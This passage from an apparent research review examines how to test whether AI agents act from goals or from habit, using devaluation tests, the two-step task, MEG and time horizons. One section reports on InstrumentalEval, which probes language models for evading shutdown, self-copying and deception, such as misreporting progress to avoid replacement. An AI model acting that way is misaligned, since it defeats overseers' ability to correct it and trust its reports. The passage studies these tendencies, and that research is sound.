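The habit-like agent stops choosing Offer A only after it has received worthless vouchers. If each worthless voucher lowers its stored value for Offer A by 20%, it switches after the fourth one.

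Language agents complicate the test because they can read the button labels. If a button said "Hotel voucher", an agent could avoid it by matching the word to the message about the hotel, without having learned what its clicks do. A cloned policy's training data may well include people following such instructions. So the buttons need uninformative labels, the agent has to learn in training what each button does, and the message must mention only the hotel.

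Schulz and Scheuber propose a version of this experiment to study compulsive behaviour in AI agents. Researchers would train one copy of an agent briefly and another at length, devalue an outcome, and test both copies without feedback. They would also describe the training history to a copy without this training. If that copy behaves the same way, the behaviour may come from text about habits in its pretraining data.

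The researchers would also ask each agent which action earns which outcome. An agent can fail a devaluation test because it doesn't know this, or because it knows but acts from habit anyway. In one experiment that Schulz and Scheuber describe, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder knew less than healthy participants about which outcome each response earned, and more often kept responding for outcomes that had become worthless. Learning to predict consequences trains this knowledge directly, but an agent still has to use it when choosing an action.

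*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports a related test in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. On a map with two equally short routes, one of which passed through the useless key, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs.

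The researchers suspect the model had learned from text that keys usually help in games. If so, that association was competing with the stated goal, although the agent ignored the key most of the time on the first map. The experiment is not a full devaluation test, because the researchers had not first trained the agent to collect keys for a reward.

### The two-step task

In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task, a test that does not need a separate devaluation stage. A first choice leads to one of two places, and each place sometimes gives a reward. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used a simplified version in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Action 1 leads to place X 75% of the time and to place Y otherwise, while action 2 does the reverse. One place gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1.

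Suppose an agent takes action 1, happens to end up in Y, and gets a reward. A simple habit is to repeat whatever came before a reward, so it takes action 1 again. An agent that knows the map switches to action 2, the better way to reach Y. If Y is the place that usually pays, action 2 earns a reward with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and action 1 with probability 0.30. The two strategies differ only after an unusual transition:

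| Last round | Habit | Model of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Usual place, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual place, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual place, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual place, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

People usually show a mixture of both patterns. Wang and colleagues used model-free RL to train a network with a memory on many short games, each with a randomly chosen high-reward place. When they froze the network's weights and tested it, its choices matched the pattern in the right-hand column, although nobody had trained it to predict where its actions led. As with the Sokoban network, training on rewards alone was enough to produce behaviour that looks like planning.

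However, the map was the same in every game. The network could have learned a fixed rule, such as "after a reward in Y, take action 2", which works without predicting anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern has other interpretations. A stronger test would be to swap where the two actions lead, tell the agent, and see whether its next choice changes.

Goal-directed and habitual control can also coexist in one artificial agent. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes an agent with two policies, one that developed the model-using pattern and another that developed the habitual pattern. When the researchers disabled the network behind the first policy, the agent's behaviour moved away from the model-using pattern.

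Researchers have also given the test to language models. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), GPT-3 played 20 rounds described in text and showed the model-using pattern. *CogBench* (2024) includes the task in a set of psychological tests for language models. But researchers had written about the task for years before GPT-3 was trained, so its training data may have included descriptions of how a good player behaves. These tests also do not compare one model before and after a change in training.

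The two-step task is based on the assumption that habits come from stored reward values. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that recent accounts instead attribute habits to repetition. This fits imitation better, because a cloned policy stores no values and becomes more likely to take the actions that appeared often in its data. Such a policy might not show the habit pattern in the table, because rewarding an action would not make it repeat that action. Outcome devaluation avoids this problem, since it tests only whether the choice changes with the worth of the outcome.

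### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Researchers have also tried to express goal-directedness as a single number. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, Matt MacDermott and colleagues ask how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a Markov decision process with a known utility function U, it is

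MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/|A|))]

where |A| is the number of possible actions and the average is over the agent's actual behaviour. The policy π_β is a model of an imperfect agent that pursues U. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β rises it chooses the best action more and more reliably.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right. Utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the model predicts its choices best when β is log 2, because the model then also gives moving towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50 under this model and −0.69 under random guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

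A mouse that understands the task perfectly but slips 20% of the time therefore scores less than a third as much as one that never slips. The researchers found the same effect in a small grid world with a cliff, where policies that acted at random more often scored lower. The score also fell as they enlarged the target area, even though the policies were optimal, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. If consequence prediction makes an agent more reliable, MEG will tend to rise for that reason alone.

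MEG also cannot distinguish a perfect habit from perfect planning while the goal stays the same, because it depends only on behaviour. Devaluation can distinguish them, but the formula then needs a correction. Suppose the cheese becomes poisonous, so utility is now −1 for getting it and 1 for avoiding it. A mouse that always runs to the cheese does as badly as possible but still scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that gives a negative score to policies that do worse than chance. With that variant, the habitual mouse scores −0.69 and a mouse that turns away from the cheese scores 0.69.

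MEG also depends on the choice of target. Any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so computing MEG for a language model with its own text as the target would mean little. For a booking agent, the target should be something its actions affect, such as which ticket the traveller gets.

### How fully an agent uses what it can do

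Everitt and colleagues' score avoids some of the confusion between goal-directedness and skill because it is relative to an agent's own capabilities. They estimate those capabilities by testing each part of a task separately. For the tower task, they first have the model estimate the height of a single block. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

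All the models measured each block less often when the measurement was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. GPT-4o could build a requested arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out which arrangement to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in a similar order on all four main tasks, so the score seems to measure something fairly stable. Telling one of the models to "really go for it" helped, but it still did not use its full abilities.

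An agent can become more successful without its goal-directedness score changing. In the earlier tower example, random choices gave 15 cm, and an agent with the skill to reach 17 cm scored 0.5 because it reached only 16 cm. Suppose prediction training gives this agent the skill to reach 19 cm, and it now reaches 17 cm. Its score is still 0.5, so it is more capable but no more goal-directed. The score distinguishes the two only if the separate skill tests cover every skill that training improved. If they leave out the ability to foresee what an action will do, any improvement in that ability will look like greater goal-directedness.

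The grid study addresses the problem of skill differently, by examining the agent's own beliefs. It trained a small network to reconstruct the map from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, then checked whether the agent's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. On average, 58% would have been, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of purpose.

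The evidence is only suggestive. In open parts of a grid, two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal, so many of the agent's mistakes would look correct even on an inaccurate map. The agent's moves also fit the true map slightly better than the decoded one (87% against 82.5%, averaged over grid sizes). Editing the activity in single layers did not change the agent's choices, so the researchers have not shown that it acts on the decoded map.

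### Whether training on outcomes changes goal pursuit

Other researchers look for instrumental goals, intermediate aims such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources that help with almost any final goal. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues asked whether language models trained with RL are more likely to pursue them. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, consists of 76 written scenarios in six categories, including evading shutdown, self-copying and deception. In one scenario, the model manages a five-day project, and a team member falls ill on the first day. The model has to write a progress report for a boss who may replace it if the project looks likely to fail. Another language model judges whether the response shows the behaviour being tested.

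If researchers compare finished models from different developers, they cannot tell whether RL or something else caused a difference. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, instead applied the benchmark to 16 saved versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers trained it first by imitation, then on preferences between pairs of answers, and finally by RL with automatically checked answers, for example in mathematics and coding:

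| Stage of training | Responses that the judge counted as instrumental |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 25.0% |
| Preference training | 38.2% |
| RL, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RL, step 800 | 22.4% |
| RL, final version | 11.8% |

RL began after preference training, so the relevant drop in the rate of instrumental responses is from 38.2% to 11.8%. The final rate was also lower than the rate after imitation. Thirteen scenarios that had produced instrumental responses after imitation no longer did, and three others began to. In a larger model of the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% after RL.

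These results count against a simple rule that training on outcomes makes models seek power, at least when the outcome is a correct answer to a self-contained problem. In such training, a model gains little from acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. RL on long tasks in a real environment might have a different effect.

The measurements are also rough. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of verdicts on average, and on only 55% at the peak, so the early rise is particularly uncertain. The researchers cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, which may not be enough for a reasoning model to finish. If its reasoning grew longer during RL, some of the decline could come from unfinished answers. Some scenarios also come close to requesting the behaviour they test for. One includes an instruction to add any steps "that humans may not immediately notice", so a model that does this may just be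 following the prompt.

More importantly, the benchmark does not measure goal-directedness. An agent can be very good at finding a cheap ticket and still accept being switched off. The experiment also did not vary consequence prediction, since none of its comparisons isolates training on what an environment returns after an action.

### How long agents work without help

The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes skilled people. For example, an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks has a time horizon of four hours. The agent may need only minutes for a four-hour task, so the time horizon measures the difficulty of the work more than how long the agent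 can run unattended.

A longer time horizon cannot show what consequence prediction contributed. Developers generally train the leading models on human text, on demonstrations and with RL, but publish few details of the data and objectives. A new model usually also differs from the last in size, data and surrounding software, so even if its developers had added a prediction loss, outsiders could not separate its effect from those of the other changes.

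The training studies allow cleaner comparisons, but they measure autonomy only indirectly. Shrivastava and colleagues recorded how agents with and without ECHO's prediction loss spent their attempts on TerminalBench-2.0, which had a limit of 20 minutes each. The last column below follows from their success and timeout rates, on the assumption that every attempt that timed out also failed:

| | Turns per attempt | Tokens written | Ended in time but failed |
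|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 24.3 | 43,200 | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, ECHO | 19.8 | 30,300 | 85.8% |
| OT-SFT, GRPO | 66.3 | 35,400 | 47.2% |
| OT-SFT, ECHO | 37.7 | 34,800 | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, GRPO | 22.0 | 49,800 | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, ECHO | 23.5 | 43,100 | 46.1% |

Both 8-billion-parameter agents timed out less often, but most of the attempts that no longer timed out still failed, so the drop may not reflect greater autonomy. The agents finished sooner, and in many cases they may have stopped too early. The 14-billion-parameter agent timed out more often but failed less often within the time limit, so its extra persistence may have been useful.

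Such statistics can improve even when training contains no information about consequences. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, the agent trained on coin flips ended 53.0% of its web sessions with its own stop command, up from 42.3% before training. The share of sessions that the system cut off because the agent kept repeating an action fell from 43.4% to 36.6%. The success rate rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%, so an agent that stops by itself may not have learned to recognise when its task is complete.

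Causing a problem on purpose would be more informative. Researchers could log the booking agent out halfway through a purchase and measure how often it notices, logs back in and checks whether the payment went through. All the agents should face the same interruption at the same point, because otherwise a better agent runs into fewer problems and has fewer chances to show that it can recover.

### A matched test

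None of the training studies described so far gave a devaluation test to agents that differed only in whether they had learned to predict consequences, and there seems to be no published experiment of this kind. It would not be hard to build from existing methods. Researchers could start with one open model and train three copies on the same expert recordings and the same pages from the site with the two unlabelled offers:

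- The first copy learns to imitate the expert. It reads the pages that follow each offer but does not learn to predict them.
- The second copy also learns to predict these pages.
- The third copy learns to predict them with the results swapped, so that Offer A appears to lead to the meal voucher and Offer B to the hotel voucher.

The researchers would then choose versions of the three copies that succeed equally often on ordinary bookings, so that a difference in skill could not explain the results. They would ask each copy what the two offers lead to, tell it that one voucher has become worthless, and record its first choice without showing it the result. In some trials, the message would instead be about a voucher that neither offer provides. An agent that also switches offers after that message is reacting to the announcement rather than to the value of its own outcome.

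If prediction makes agents more goal-directed, the second copy should switch more often than the first when its usual voucher loses its value. If the second copy can name both outcomes correctly but keeps choosing Offer A after the hotel closes, prediction has taught it about the site without changing how it decides. With 400 trials per copy, a difference of 10 percentage points would be nearly three standard errors, but the researchers would still have to repeat the training several times.

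The third copy is the most specific check. Suppose all three copies have learned from the expert to choose Offer A, and the meal voucher then becomes worthless. The second copy should stay with Offer A, which gives the hotel voucher. If the third copy acts on its predictions, it should abandon Offer A, because it has learned that Offer A leads to the meal voucher. A copy that acts from habit would choose Offer A whichever voucher lost its value.
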